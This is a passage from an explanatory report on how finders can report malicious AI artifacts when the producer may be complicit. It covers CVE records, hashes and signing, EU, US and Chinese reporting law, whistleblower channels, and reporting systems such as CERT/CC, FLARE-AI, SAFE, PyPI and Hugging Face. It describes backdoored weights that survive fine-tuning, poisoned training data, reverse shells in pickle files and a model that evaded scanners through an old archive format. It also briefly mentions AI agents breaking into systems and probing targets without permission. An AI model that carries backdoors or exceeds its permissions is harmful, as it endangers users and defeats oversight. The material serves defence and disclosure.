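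Under the rules, a CNA that still can't decide after a good-faith effort should assign an ID so that people can refer to the issue. The CNA may also leave the cause out of the record until it can determine it. A finder with a reproducible trigger could therefore get an ID without showing whether the backdoor came from the producer, a contractor or a stranger's web pages. If the producer is a CNA and denies the problem, the finder is better off once her evidence is public, because the decision then goes to a Root without her having to open a dispute.

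### Records that match the wrong users

A tool that compares only version numbers can produce false alarms even from an accurate record. Rank Math SEO PRO is a plugin for WordPress, which is software for building websites. In October 2026, some downloads of version 3.0.123 contained malware, but only for about 11 hours. The text of the CVE record, which CIRCL reproduces, includes these limits and a warning that having version 3.0.123 doesn't prove that a site is compromised. But the machine-readable part of the record lists version 3.0.123 as affected without any such limits.

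A tool using that field would warn people who had downloaded a clean copy. It would also report no problem for someone who activated the malicious copy and then updated to 3.0.124, even though the malware could have left backdoors on the site. The record lists signs of infection, such as unauthorised administrator accounts, but users have to check for those separately.

The same could happen with a model if an attacker replaced its files for an afternoon and then restored the originals. The repository's name would not change, so a useful warning would have to identify the exact upload and give hashes of the malicious files. The records for the Perl modules include hashes, which are safer than descriptions. In one record, the text gives the wrong folder for the malicious script, apparently copied from the other module's record, but the list of hashes gives the right one.

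### Copies that remain after removal

A host can remove only the copies it controls. In May 2026, two marketplaces offered the malicious version of Nx Console, an extension for programmers. GCVE's *Compromised Nx Console version 18.95.0* (2026) reports that one marketplace stopped offering it after about 18 minutes and the other after about 36. Users of the second marketplace could still install it for 21 minutes after the first removal.

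Private copies of a malicious package can outlast its removal from a public registry. After npm removed a hijacked package on 8 September 2025, companies that kept their own copies of npm's packages could still deliver the bad version to their staff. An advisory in the GCVE database included instructions for them to delete it. Five days after the removal, the package's owner published a new version with a higher number to help replace the bad one in those private copies. Users also had to clear their local caches and rebuild any web pages that contained the malicious code.

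A program set to work offline will keep loading a malicious model from its own disk, and a mirror (another site that copies a host's files) may continue to distribute it. An honest producer can put clean files in the original repository, and programs that fetch the latest version will receive them. Programs that users have fixed to the bad version will not, although fixing the version is otherwise a sensible precaution against unexpected changes.

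If the repository disappears without explanation, people whose programs stop working may look for another copy. A host can discourage this by leaving a page at the old address that explains the removal and lists the hashes of the malicious files.

Derivatives are harder to trace, and the risk depends on the type of malicious content. A payload in a pickle file usually doesn't survive fine-tuning, because the training program saves the new weights in a new file without the payload. But whoever made the derivative probably ran the payload when loading the original. The attacker may have stolen that person's upload token, so the host should check what the account published afterwards. A backdoor in the weights can survive in the derivative, and so can a malicious chat template if the maker copied it with the tokenizer.

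### What hashes, signatures and ingredient lists can find

Suppose a host removes a base model because its weights contain a backdoor, and publishes the hash of the weights file, but five copies remain elsewhere. A lineage record, which lists the model a derivative came from, might help identify some copies that don't match the hash.

| Remaining copy | Does the hash match? | Does a public lineage record help? |
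|---|---|---|
| A hospital's download of the original | Yes | No |
| An exact copy on a mirror | Yes | Probably not |
| A compressed version that credits the base model | No | Yes |
| A company's private fine-tuned version | No | No |
| A merged model published without credit | No | No |

The hash identifies exact copies, but the hospital has to check its own files because nobody else knows it has a copy. Even converting the model to another format changes the file's hash. Hashing each block of weights separately would identify a converted copy if the numbers were unchanged, and perhaps a fine-tuned copy if only some blocks were altered. It would not identify the compressed version if compression had changed every number.

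Hugging Face lets producers name the base model on a derivative's page, which creates a public record of lineage. The host could use this record to contact the maker of the compressed version. But producers enter the information themselves, and some omit it or get it wrong. The record also shows only which models might have inherited the backdoor. Further training can weaken a backdoor, as Souly and colleagues found, so someone has to test each derivative.

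Under the CVE rules, a record can list a product's status as "unknown" until someone has investigated it. Products that share vulnerable code must share one CVE ID, but if a CNA isn't sure whether the code is shared, it should issue separate IDs. For a base model with a thousand derivatives, that advice could produce a thousand records for one backdoor, unless CNAs agreed to treat inherited weights as shared code.

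An AI bill of materials lists the models, model versions, datasets and software that went into an AI system. If the company with the private fine-tuned version had recorded the base model's name and hash in one when it built its product, it could search its lists as soon as the warning appeared and find every product that used the model. Without such a list, it would have to ask its engineers what they remembered downloading.

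The list may omit poisoned data, either because a complicit producer left it out or because an honest one didn't know about it. Large web datasets can change after publication, so an entry for one would also need hashes of the data that the producer downloaded. The producer would also need to have kept that data for anyone to examine it.

Model signing can protect users when an attacker steals a producer's upload password. The producer signs hashes of the model's files with a private key. An attacker without that key can't produce a valid signature, so users who reject files without a valid signature will not load the attacker's version. If an attacker stole the key itself on a known date, the producer can tell users to distrust everything signed since then.

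A valid signature doesn't mean that a file is harmless, as LiteLLM's malicious release of October 2026 showed. A complicit producer can sign anything, and the signature on a derivative doesn't verify the base model.

Signatures can still help a finder who suspects the producer. If she saves a malicious model along with its valid signature, the producer can't plausibly claim that she fabricated the file. It could claim that someone stole its key or tampered with its build system, and the signature alone wouldn't show whether that was true. But the dispute would then be about who had access to the key, which the producer's own records could help settle.

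## Laws and official channels that do not depend on the producer

A court or public authority can sometimes force a producer to hand over records of who had access to its signing key, which a finder can't do. Some laws also require companies to report attacks on their own products, and others let an outsider or an employee report directly to an authority. Legislators mostly had honest companies in mind, so several of these routes involve the producer sooner than the finder would like.

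### What manufacturers must report in the EU

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) sets security rules for "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software supplied commercially on the EU market. Most of the rules apply from 11 December 2027, but since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are exploiting, and any severe incident that affects the products' security. This reporting duty includes products already on the market (Jones Day, 2026).

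The severe-incident category suits malicious content better because it doesn't depend on whether a deliberate backdoor counts as a "vulnerability". An incident is severe if it has put malicious code into the product or a user's systems, or could do so. However, *Severe incident having an impact on the security of a product* explains that the incident must have harmed the systems that the manufacturer uses to develop, produce or maintain the product. Attacks like those on SolarWinds's build system and LiteLLM's release process would fit. A backdoor that arrived inside a downloaded base model fits less clearly, though the manufacturer would probably have to report it as an exploited vulnerability once someone used it against customers.

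The manufacturer has 24 hours from becoming aware of the event to send an early warning, and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. The final report on a vulnerability is due 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available, and the final report on an incident is due a month after the 72-hour notification. According to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026), the manufacturer uses one online form to send each notification to both a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. That CSIRT then passes it to CSIRTs in other countries where the product is available.

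The time limit for reporting starts when the manufacturer becomes aware, which the European Commission takes to mean that a first assessment has reached a reasonable degree of certainty. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, notes that the knowledge can come from a customer's complaint or a media report. cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) adds that the reporting platform doesn't yet record when a manufacturer became aware of an exploited vulnerability. The finder's dated message may therefore be the best outside evidence of when the manufacturer knew. A manufacturer that confirmed the finder's report and then stayed silent for a month would have broken the law, whether or not anyone could prove that it planted the code.

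The manufacturer must also inform affected users, and CSIRTs may do so if it does not. The manufacturer can ask the CSIRT that first receives the notification to delay sharing it with other countries. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* allows such a delay only in exceptional circumstances and on cybersecurity-related grounds, and the CSIRT decides. A complicit manufacturer could misuse this request, but it is unlikely to report itself. The reporting duty is most useful when an honest company has been attacked and would prefer to keep quiet about it.

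### How far the act reaches models, free software and hosts

Many shared models fall outside the CRA because nobody supplies them commercially. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's final guidance, explains that free software is normally exempt if its publisher charges nothing for it. The software can still count as commercial if the publisher uses it to make money from other services, or requires users' personal data for purposes beyond security and compatibility. A company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid platform might therefore be a manufacturer, even though a student who shares the same kind of model is not.

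The act also applies when a company builds someone else's model into a product. The law firm CMS considers any business that sells such a product under its own name to be the manufacturer, even if it downloaded the model for free. CMS also treats fine-tuning as a strong sign that a company has modified a product enough to take on a manufacturer's duties. It puts the maximum penalty at €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover.

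| Who | Duty to report | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Throwaway account sharing a free model | None | No commercial activity |
| University group sharing a free model | Usually none | The same |
| Company whose paid software an attacker altered | Yes, a severe incident | It is the manufacturer |
| Company that builds a downloaded model into an app it sells | Yes, for the app | It is the manufacturer of the app |
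| Host that only stores uploads | None for those uploads | Storing files is not supplying a product |

Open-source stewards have lighter duties. They are organisations, such as foundations, that give lasting support to free software intended for commercial use. Article 24, which SpringLex reproduces, requires a steward to report exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that it takes part in development. It must report severe incidents only if they affect systems that it provides for that development. ENISA's factsheet lists stewards among the platform's users without giving them a separate start date. But under the act's closing provisions, which Prighter reproduces, only Article 14 and a chapter on conformity assessment bodies apply early. Read literally, those provisions mean that Article 24 doesn't apply until December 2027.

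It is unclear whether model weights on their own are software under the act, which defines software as something that "consists of computer code". A March 2026 draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) describes computer code as instructions, either for a processor or in a programming language. Loading scripts and the instructions in a pickle file match that description, and a chat template probably does too. Weights stored only as numbers don't obviously match it, although they would still be part of any app that a company built around them.

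According to the act's recitals, which explain its purpose, hosting software on an open repository doesn't by itself make the host a distributor. Hugging Face would therefore have no duty under the CRA to tell an authority about a stranger's malicious upload. The Digital Services Act, a separate EU law, requires hosts to provide an electronic way to report illegal content. If the host then removes a file, it must normally give the uploader its reasons, including whether it acted on a notice. It may reveal who sent the notice only if strictly necessary, but the finder should still assume that the uploader will learn that somebody complained.

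### When the law sends the report to the producer

From December 2027, the CRA will require a manufacturer that identifies a vulnerability in a component to report it to whoever makes or maintains that component. This is sensible for a programming error, but a company that found a backdoor like the one in xz in its own product would have to tell the xz maintainer, a step Freund deliberately avoided. The provision has no exception for a suspect maintainer. A company could argue that planted code isn't a vulnerability, or it could tell its CSIRT first and the maintainer shortly afterwards, but no court has ruled on either approach.

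Article 15 will let anyone report a vulnerability, an incident or a wider cyber threat to a CSIRT or ENISA. If the report concerns an exploited vulnerability or a severe incident, the CSIRT must "without undue delay inform the manufacturer". The article doesn't require this for a cyber threat or an unexploited vulnerability. Whether a complicit manufacturer hears of a report about a malicious model could therefore depend on how the CSIRT classifies the model. If the uploader is an anonymous account with no commercial activity, there may be no manufacturer to inform.

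"Undue" leaves some room for judgement. A CSIRT could reasonably argue that a day spent helping the host save its login records was a justified delay. The finder can make such a delay more likely by explaining in her first message why she suspects the producer and asking for a telephone call before anyone contacts the producer.

Importers have one route that avoids the manufacturer. An importer that has reason to believe a product poses a significant risk because of "non-technical risk factors", such as a foreign government's influence over the manufacturer, must inform the market surveillance authorities, but the act doesn't require it to tell the manufacturer. This route also opens in December 2027, and it is for companies that bring products into the EU, so someone who downloads a free model can't use it.

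### National coordinators under NIS2

A finder in the EU can report to an authority before December 2027. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), known as NIS2, requires each member state to name a CSIRT as its coordinator for vulnerability disclosure. Under the relevant article, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, the coordinator helps people who report vulnerabilities, contacts the organisations concerned and negotiates disclosure dates. It must let people report anonymously if they ask to, and must follow up their reports diligently.

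The coordinator ordinarily contacts the producer, but the article sets no deadline for this, so the finder can ask the coordinator to speak to the host first. Anonymity protects the finder from a hostile producer, but it makes follow-up questions, such as which version of a file she tested, harder to resolve unless she leaves a way to answer them.

NIS2 is a directive, so each country has to write it into its own law, and the results differ. ENISA's *CVD Policy* describes a German portal where finders can report anonymously to the BSI, the federal cybersecurity office. Greece had named its coordinator but was still drafting the detailed rules. A finder whose national system is unfinished could report to the coordinator in the producer's or host's country, or to a private body such as CERT/CC.

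### Incident duties and complaints under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act separately requires some AI providers to report "serious incidents", which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, must report them to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, providers of those systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, will have to report to national authorities, normally within 15 days but sooner for deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure.

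A company that uses a high-risk system and identifies a serious incident must first inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. This order is awkward if the provider is the suspect. A shared model that steals passwords will rarely meet these definitions, and most accounts that publish such models are far too small to count as providers of models with systemic risk.

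The AI Office also accepts reports that the AI Act doesn't require. CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations* describes three channels, which differ in who can use them.

| Channel | Who may use it | Can the reporter be anonymous? |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower Tool | People with a professional connection to the provider | Yes |
| Complaint Tool | Any person or organisation | No |
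| Channel for downstream providers | Companies that build on general-purpose models | No |

An outside finder would use the Complaint Tool. The European Commission requires her name, contact details, the country where the incident occurred and a detailed description of the alleged violation. She has to allege a breach of the AI Act, which doesn't specifically forbid planting a backdoor. A provider of a systemic-risk model must assess serious risks and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity, so a deliberate backdoor in such a model would probably violate those duties. If the model is small and free, she would struggle to name a duty the provider had broken.

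### Employees who know that their employer is complicit

An engineer who saw a colleague deliberately add poisoned examples can tell an authority what the producer knew and which records would prove it.

The AI Office's Whistleblower Tool launched at the end of November 2025, and employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies are among those who may use it (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). The AI Office can ask reporters questions through a secure inbox without learning who they are (European Commission, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). The tool covers only providers that the AI Office supervises, so an employee of a small company with a poisoned speech model would have to report to a different authority.

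Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* warned that the tool's early users would have no legal protection against retaliation by their employers. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) stated that from 2 August 2026 the EU's Whistleblower Directive would protect people who report breaches of the AI Act. The directive lets employees report to an authority without raising the matter at work first. It protects those who go public only in limited circumstances, for example if the authority has failed to act in time, or if the employee has reasonable grounds to believe that someone may hide or destroy evidence. The second exception could matter if a complicit producer controls the training logs.

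California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, protects fewer people. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and only those employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk". That term covers only risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

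A backdoor that leaves out password checks for one customer would usually fall short of SB 53's threshold, and a data engineer who noticed poisoned examples by chance might not be a covered employee. An older California law may still protect employees when SB 53 doesn't apply. It covers employees more generally when they report suspected violations of law to a government agency, and deliberately distributing malicious code can be a crime.

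SB 53 also requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The channel is useful when one team has hidden a problem from the company's leadership, but using it is dangerous if the leadership ordered what the employee is reporting. SB 53 does not protect an employee who sends evidence to a journalist or directly to Hugging Face. If the file is spreading quickly, the employee could report to an authority and ask it to contact the host immediately.

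### China's vulnerability rules

China's rules on security vulnerabilities in network products took effect on 1 September 2021. A producer that learns of a vulnerability in its product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. The CRA's first deadline is shorter but applies only to exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents, while the Chinese duty also covers unexploited vulnerabilities. The Chinese rules encourage but don't require outside finders to report to the ministry.

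China's 2021 regulations on vulnerabilities in network products restrict what finders can do with the information. A finder may not publish a vulnerability before the producer has a fix, unless she has discussed early publication with the producer and the authorities have assessed it. She may not exaggerate the danger, publish tools designed to exploit the vulnerability, or give undisclosed information to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's producer.

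A finder in China who suspects a Chinese producer is therefore in a difficult position. To publish early, she would have to consult the suspect, and a report to CERT/CC would go to a foreign organisation. If the malicious file is on Hugging Face, she might argue that Hugging Face provides the service that delivers it, but the ministry could answer that the producer is whoever uploaded the model. It is also unclear whether planted code counts as a vulnerability under these rules. Her safest legal option is to report to the ministry, although users abroad may hear nothing for some time.

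A finder outside China can expect a Chinese producer to pass her report to the ministry. Even an honest producer may then be unable to discuss undisclosed details with a foreign coordinator, so a brief or evasive reply is weak evidence that it is complicit. The finder can ask questions the producer may be freer to answer, such as whether it made a particular upload.

The Chinese government presents the rules as a way to get vulnerabilities fixed promptly and to stop people from trading in them. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, argued in 2023 that the ministry's database also gives organisations linked to Chinese intelligence early access to vulnerabilities they could use for hacking. Microsoft had suggested in 2022 that the rules might explain an increase in attacks by Chinese state groups using previously unknown vulnerabilities. Both accounts could be true, since a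 report that helps a company write a fix can also help an agency plan an attack, but the evidence that agencies use the reports this way is circumstantial.

The disagreement matters more for some kinds of malicious content than others. A government can do little with a reverse shell in a pickle file, because the shell connects only to the original attacker's server, but anyone who knows a backdoor's trigger can use it. A finder who worries about that could send the producer evidence of the bad behaviour and hold back the trigger until the host has acted.

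### Official channels in the United States

The United States has no general law that requires private finders to report malicious software. Finders can report to CISA, which takes reports of incidents and vulnerabilities, or to the FBI if they suspect a crime. No rule like the CRA's Article 15 requires either agency to inform the producer.

With the right court order, the FBI can obtain information that a coordinator can't, such as a host's login records or the account details behind a rented server. It can also ask a company to preserve evidence, as it did with SolarWinds. But investigators may tell the finder nothing afterwards, and they may prefer to watch an attacker's server for a while before anyone shuts it down. She should therefore report to the host as well, so that downloads stop.

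Two proposed bodies could make this simpler. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI information sharing and analysis centre, led by the Department of Homeland Security, where operators of critical infrastructure would exchange threat warnings. Such centres normally serve their members, so an independent finder might have no direct access. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* mentions a separate AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, but only as something federal initiatives have called for. According to the article, CERT/CC and a new voluntary reporting form are expected to supply reports to bodies of this kind. For now, a finder with a live malicious file is better off using the agencies that already take reports.

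### Legal risks for the person who reports

In most countries, a finder takes little legal risk by downloading a public model and examining it on her own computer. The risk grows if she accesses someone else's system. JFrog's decoy machine only waited for commands from the attacker's server. Logging in to that server with a password found in the payload would have been riskier, because computer-misuse laws generally forbid access without permission, even to a criminal's machine. The same applies to using credentials that appear to belong to a victim. She can tell the owner that they have leaked without testing whether they work.

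In 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main federal computer-crime law. This policy doesn't bind state prosecutors, other countries or companies that sue for damages. In the EU, ENISA describes national disclosure policies as a way to protect ethical hackers from prosecution and civil liability if they follow good practice. The extent of that protection depends on each country's law. From December 2027, the CRA will also provide that reporting does not in itself increase the reporter's liability and that the authorities must keep the reporter's information confidential. Neither provision excuses obtaining the evidence illegally.

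Many companies publish "safe harbour" policies that promise not to sue researchers who follow certain rules. These usually cover only the company's own systems, so Hugging Face's permission would not stop an uploader from suing. They also often require the researcher to report privately and wait before publishing, which a complicit producer could use to keep the finder quiet. She should read the policy before accepting it, especially if it comes with a payment.

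Licences can create smaller problems. An open licence normally lets the finder inspect a model but may restrict whether she can pass on copies. A commercial service may forbid automated testing or probing of its model's internal workings, and could close her account if she does either. If the original file is still online, she can avoid copying it by sending a coordinator its hash and web address instead.

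A researcher runs a greater risk of a defamation claim if she accuses the producer of planting a backdoor than if she only describes what the file does. In England, a defendant who relies on truth has to prove that the accusation is substantially true. US law is generally more favorable to defendants, but defending even a weak lawsuit is expensive. Many legal systems give some protection to honest reports made privately to an authority with a proper interest in them, and less to the same accusation posted on social media.

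Sexual images of children in a dataset need different treatment from other evidence, because in many countries it is a crime to possess or send them, even in order to report them. A finder who comes across them should stop downloading, make no copies, and send no images to the host, a coordinator or a colleague. She can record the dataset's name, the row number and the web address, and give them to the police or an official hotline, such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States. The police or hotline can tell her what to do with anything already on her computer.

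Researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory used this kind of indirect method in 2023 to examine LAION-5B, a list of billions of web addresses for images. They identified more than 1,000 illegal images by comparing hashes and having child-protection organisations confirm the matches. LAION, the group that published the list, withdrew it and later released a cleaned version.

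## Reporting channels for AI flaws and how to choose among them

A finder who has confirmed that a model, dataset or loading script is malicious still has to decide where to report it. Since 2023, several groups have built reporting channels specifically for AI, but they designed them assuming that the producer is honest. Some of these channels also work well for a finder who suspects the producer, if she changes the default settings.

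### From software vulnerabilities to AI flaws

Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which runs CERT/CC, set up an AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT) in 2023. CERT/CC staff published lessons from coordinating machine-learning cases the following year. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons such cases are hard to handle. A model's outputs vary, so there is no sharp line between an exploited model and an unexploited one. Companies also change their online models without showing users a version number, which can make a problem impossible to reproduce once they have fixed it.

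In 2024 Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee proposed "coordinated flaw disclosure", which extends CVD to AI problems that aren't security vulnerabilities, such as bias. Organisers tried the idea at that year's DEF CON, a large hacking conference. Participants received a description of what a model was for and which problems counted, then submitted statistical evidence of flaws. An independent panel handled disputes. Such a panel would be valuable when the producer is a suspect, because the producer's denial would not decide the outcome. But while an event's organisers can set rules in advance, nobody can make a complicit producer accept them outside an event.

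A 2024 workshop led to a wider call in 2025, from Longpre and co-authors, for standard report forms, disclosure programmes at AI companies and shared infrastructure for passing reports on. They define a flaw as any set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a safety or security policy, whether or not anyone intended it. This definition covers a planted backdoor even if people disagree about whether it is a "vulnerability".

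### Twelve reporting systems compared

Longpre and colleagues then compared 12 existing systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Nine of the experts worked for AI developers, and four worked for CERT/CC, the US cybersecurity agency CISA or the research organisation MITRE.

Three of the 12 systems let reporters stay anonymous, nine offer a way to make the problem public, and eight coordinate with other organisations. The forms range from seven fields on OpenAI's security form to 53 on the one for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI.

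For a finder who suspects the producer, the most important difference between channels is who reads the report. Four of the 12 systems belong to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and accept reports only about their owner's products, so using one would alert the suspected company. The other eight accept reports about any AI system. Of these, only CERT/CC and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, allow anonymity. The AI Incident Database doesn't coordinate with affected companies, so CERT/CC is the only one of the 12 that accepts reports about any producer, allows anonymity, coordinates a response and can publish the result. Its form has 13 required fields, compared with four on OpenAI's security form.

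None of the 12 reporting channels in the survey belongs to a host such as Hugging Face or PyPI. The survey covers places to report flaws in AI products, but a person who finds a malicious file usually wants it taken down.

### FLARE-AI and its list of recipients

FLARE-AI, which Longpre and colleagues built after the survey, is a single form for reports that can go to many recipients. It first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves sexual images of children. A yes to the third question stops the normal process and directs the reporter to the proper authorities. The answers to the first two determine which of four types the report falls under, such as a security incident or a hazard, and which questions appear next. Reporters must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30.

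The form produces a file that other organisations' software can read. When the reporter names a model, FLARE-AI automatically adds the model's developer and relevant coordinators and databases to a list of possible recipients. The reporter chooses from this list before anything is sent.

The paper describes no procedure for cases where the developer is the suspect. Its question about bad intent covers people who might exploit the flaw, but not a developer who might have planted it, and there is no way to mark a recipient as someone who shouldn't be told yet. The design also gives developers the full technical details, while incident databases receive only public information. This makes sense for an accidental flaw, but if the developer planted the flaw, the default would send the most complete evidence to the suspect.

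A finder who doesn't want the developer to receive a FLARE-AI report can remove the developer from the recipient list, or download the report and send it only to recipients she trusts. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports by default, so preparing one doesn't alert anyone. She should read the file before sending it, because the example in the paper includes the reporter's email address.

The current design also doesn't cover flaws that spread through fine-tuning or shared training data, which Longpre and colleagues leave to future work. A finder reporting a poisoned base model would have to explain in the free text which derivatives might be affected.

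*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes the reporting system released on 1 July 2026 as a demo that delivers reports only to a few organisations that have agreed to receive them. For the rest, it generates a list of recipients and a file to download.

One of the working connections leads to the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), CERT/CC's online platform. According to Carnegie Mellon University, specialists from CERT/CC and AISIRT review each report that arrives this way and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected developers, vendors and companies that build on their products. They can also issue CVE IDs and public notes. Neither account includes the number of reports delivered or confirmation that routing is complete, so a finder with an urgent case should contact CERT/CC directly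 and attach the FLARE-AI file. CERT/CC normally contacts the developer next, so the first sentence of her message should ask it to wait and explain why.

### SAFE and sharing among companies

The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 100 organisations that Nvidia launched in July 2026, has proposed a different kind of channel, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) opened a draft of the proposal for comment on 4 August. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped write the draft. SAFE is modelled on NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation, which collects accounts of mistakes so that the whole industry can learn from them.

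According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), the draft would have members report cases in which an AI system breaks into someone else's system, exposes confidential information or keeps probing a target after its operator suspects it has no permission. They would tell affected organisations as soon as possible, send SAFE a confidential report within four business days, and normally publish a preliminary account within 30 days. Cybersecurity Dive also reports a 72-hour limit for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data. Members would also have to preserve evidence such as prompts, tool calls and the AI system's permissions.

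SAFE would cover few of the malicious artifacts in this report. The July intrusion into Hugging Face would qualify because AI agents carried it out, but a person who uploads a reverse shell in a pickle file is not operating an AI system. The member organisation involved is also the one that must report, and it would be unlikely to report itself if it were complicit.

One of SAFE's rules would improve any reporting system for malicious content: "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." The operator of an AI agent can't excuse not reporting an event by saying the agent mistook its target for a simulation. A host could apply the same rule to uploads and act on a dangerous file without first deciding whether the uploader was a criminal, a victim or a researcher.

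SAFE does not yet accept reports. Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still presents it as a request for comments. By October the Linux Foundation was running the alliance and vetting hundreds of companies that wanted to join, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were not members. When asked whether rivals would share information, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy accepted that some would wonder whether it was good for their own company. The SAFE draft also offers no legal protection to companies that disclose something damaging.

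Large developers exchange some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose sharing arrangements cover data poisoning. An independent finder can't rely on access to that exchange, and the forum's members might include the developer she suspects.

### What the hosts accept and promise

PyPI has the clearest procedure. Its *Reporting a security issue* page, last updated in September 2026, tells finders to log in, open the Security tab on the project's page and click "Report project as malware". The form asks for the project's address, an explanation and a link to the suspicious lines in PyPI's file viewer. Valid reports include those about packages that imitate another package's name, steal data or receive commands from a remote server. PyPI takes reports of problems with PyPI itself at a security email address and asks people not to discuss those problems in public.

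PyPI promises to acknowledge emails within 48 hours but sets no deadline for malware reports. Even so, the Python Developer Tooling Handbook reports that PyPI received more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025 and closed 66% within four hours and 92% within 24 hours. It relied on one full-time safety engineer, a few volunteer administrators and outside researchers. Closed reports include those PyPI rejected, so the figures measure how quickly it reviewed reports, not how often it removed malware.

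PyPI's malware reporting form is not anonymous, because PyPI wants to track reports and prevent abuse (*Malware Reporting Evolved*, 2024). A finder who fears retaliation could ask a coordinator to file the report.

Hugging Face's written material covers scanning in more detail than reports from people. Hugging Face scans every file at each upload and warns visitors if any file looks unsafe. *Malware Scanning* advises the repository's owner to remove the suspicious file, after which the repository "will appear back as safe". This leaves the remedy to the uploader. A complicit uploader could clear the warning by deleting the file, and people who had already loaded it would see no sign of a problem.

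In practice, finders write to Hugging Face's security team. HiddenLayer did so about the false OpenAI repository, and Hugging Face removed it. But Hugging Face left test-lora-weights online for months after Ali reported it, and does not promise a response time on its scanning page. A later version of HiddenLayer's advisory lists several other repositories that users should treat as dangerous, so it is worth asking the host to search for related uploads. Before using a repository's report form or discussion page, a finder should check whether the uploader can read the report.

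When a malicious model evades scanners in a new way, the live file should be reported to Hugging Face first, since a bounty programme can't take it down. The evasion method deserves a second report to huntr, Protect AI's bounty programme for weaknesses in model files. For example, the false Qwen2 model used an old PyTorch archive format, and *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* records that every scanner on the site either found no issue or had not finished. Protect AI supplies one of those scanners, and its *4M Models Scanned* states that its teams had used more than 200 huntr reports to improve it.

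The third host to consider is the provider of the attacker's server, which for the false Qwen2 model was AWS. The finders reported the server to AWS's Trust & Safety team. Such a report should give the server's address and when the finder saw it respond, because an attacker may rent the machine for only a few days.

### Whom to tell first

The table covers three kinds of malicious content in each of the producer's four situations. "W" marks a choice that written guidance supports, mostly CERT/CC's general advice. "P" marks a choice that PyPI's policy supports for packages, though extending it to models is an inference. "I" marks a choice inferred from the cases and arguments in earlier sections.

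| Producer | Malicious content | First recipient | Second recipient | When to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware | Load-time code | Host (P) | Producer (W) | When the host blocks the file, or after 24 hours (I) |
| Unaware | Poisoned data | Producer (W) | Coordinator, if the producer is slow (W) | When a clean version is ready, or after 45 days (W) |
| Unaware | Backdoored weights | Producer (W) | Coordinator, if the producer is slow (W) | When a remedy is ready, or after 45 days (W) |
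| Impersonated or hijacked | Load-time code | Host (P) | Real organisation, by telephone (I) | When the host blocks the file, or after 24 hours (I) |
| Impersonated or hijacked | Poisoned data | Host (I) | Real organisation, by telephone (I) | When the host has saved its records, or after a week (I) |
| Impersonated or hijacked | Backdoored weights | Host (I) | Real organisation, by telephone (I) | When someone else has confirmed the behaviour (I) |
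| Infiltrated by an insider | Load-time code | Host (P) | One senior person, by telephone (I) | When the host blocks the file, or after 24 hours (I) |
| Infiltrated by an insider | Poisoned data | Coordinator (I) | One senior person, by telephone (I) | After confirmation, within 45 days (I) |
| Infiltrated by an insider | Backdoored weights | Coordinator (I) | One senior person, by telephone (I) | After confirmation, within 45 days (I) |
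| Complicit | Load-time code | Host (P) | Coordinator (I) | When the host blocks the file, or after 24 hours (I) |
| Complicit | Poisoned data | Host (I) | Coordinator (I) | When the host has saved its records, or after a week (I) |
| Complicit | Backdoored weights | Coordinator (I) | Host (I) | After confirmation, without notice to the producer (I) |

Written guidance fully supports only seven of the 36 choices in the table, all for cases where the producer doesn't know about the problem. Twenty-five are inferences, so disagreeing with one of them doesn't break an established rule.

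The finder usually doesn't know which of the four situations she is in. This hardly matters for load-time code, because the host is the first place to report it in all four. The host can read the code, save the upload records and stop the downloads, whoever put the file there.

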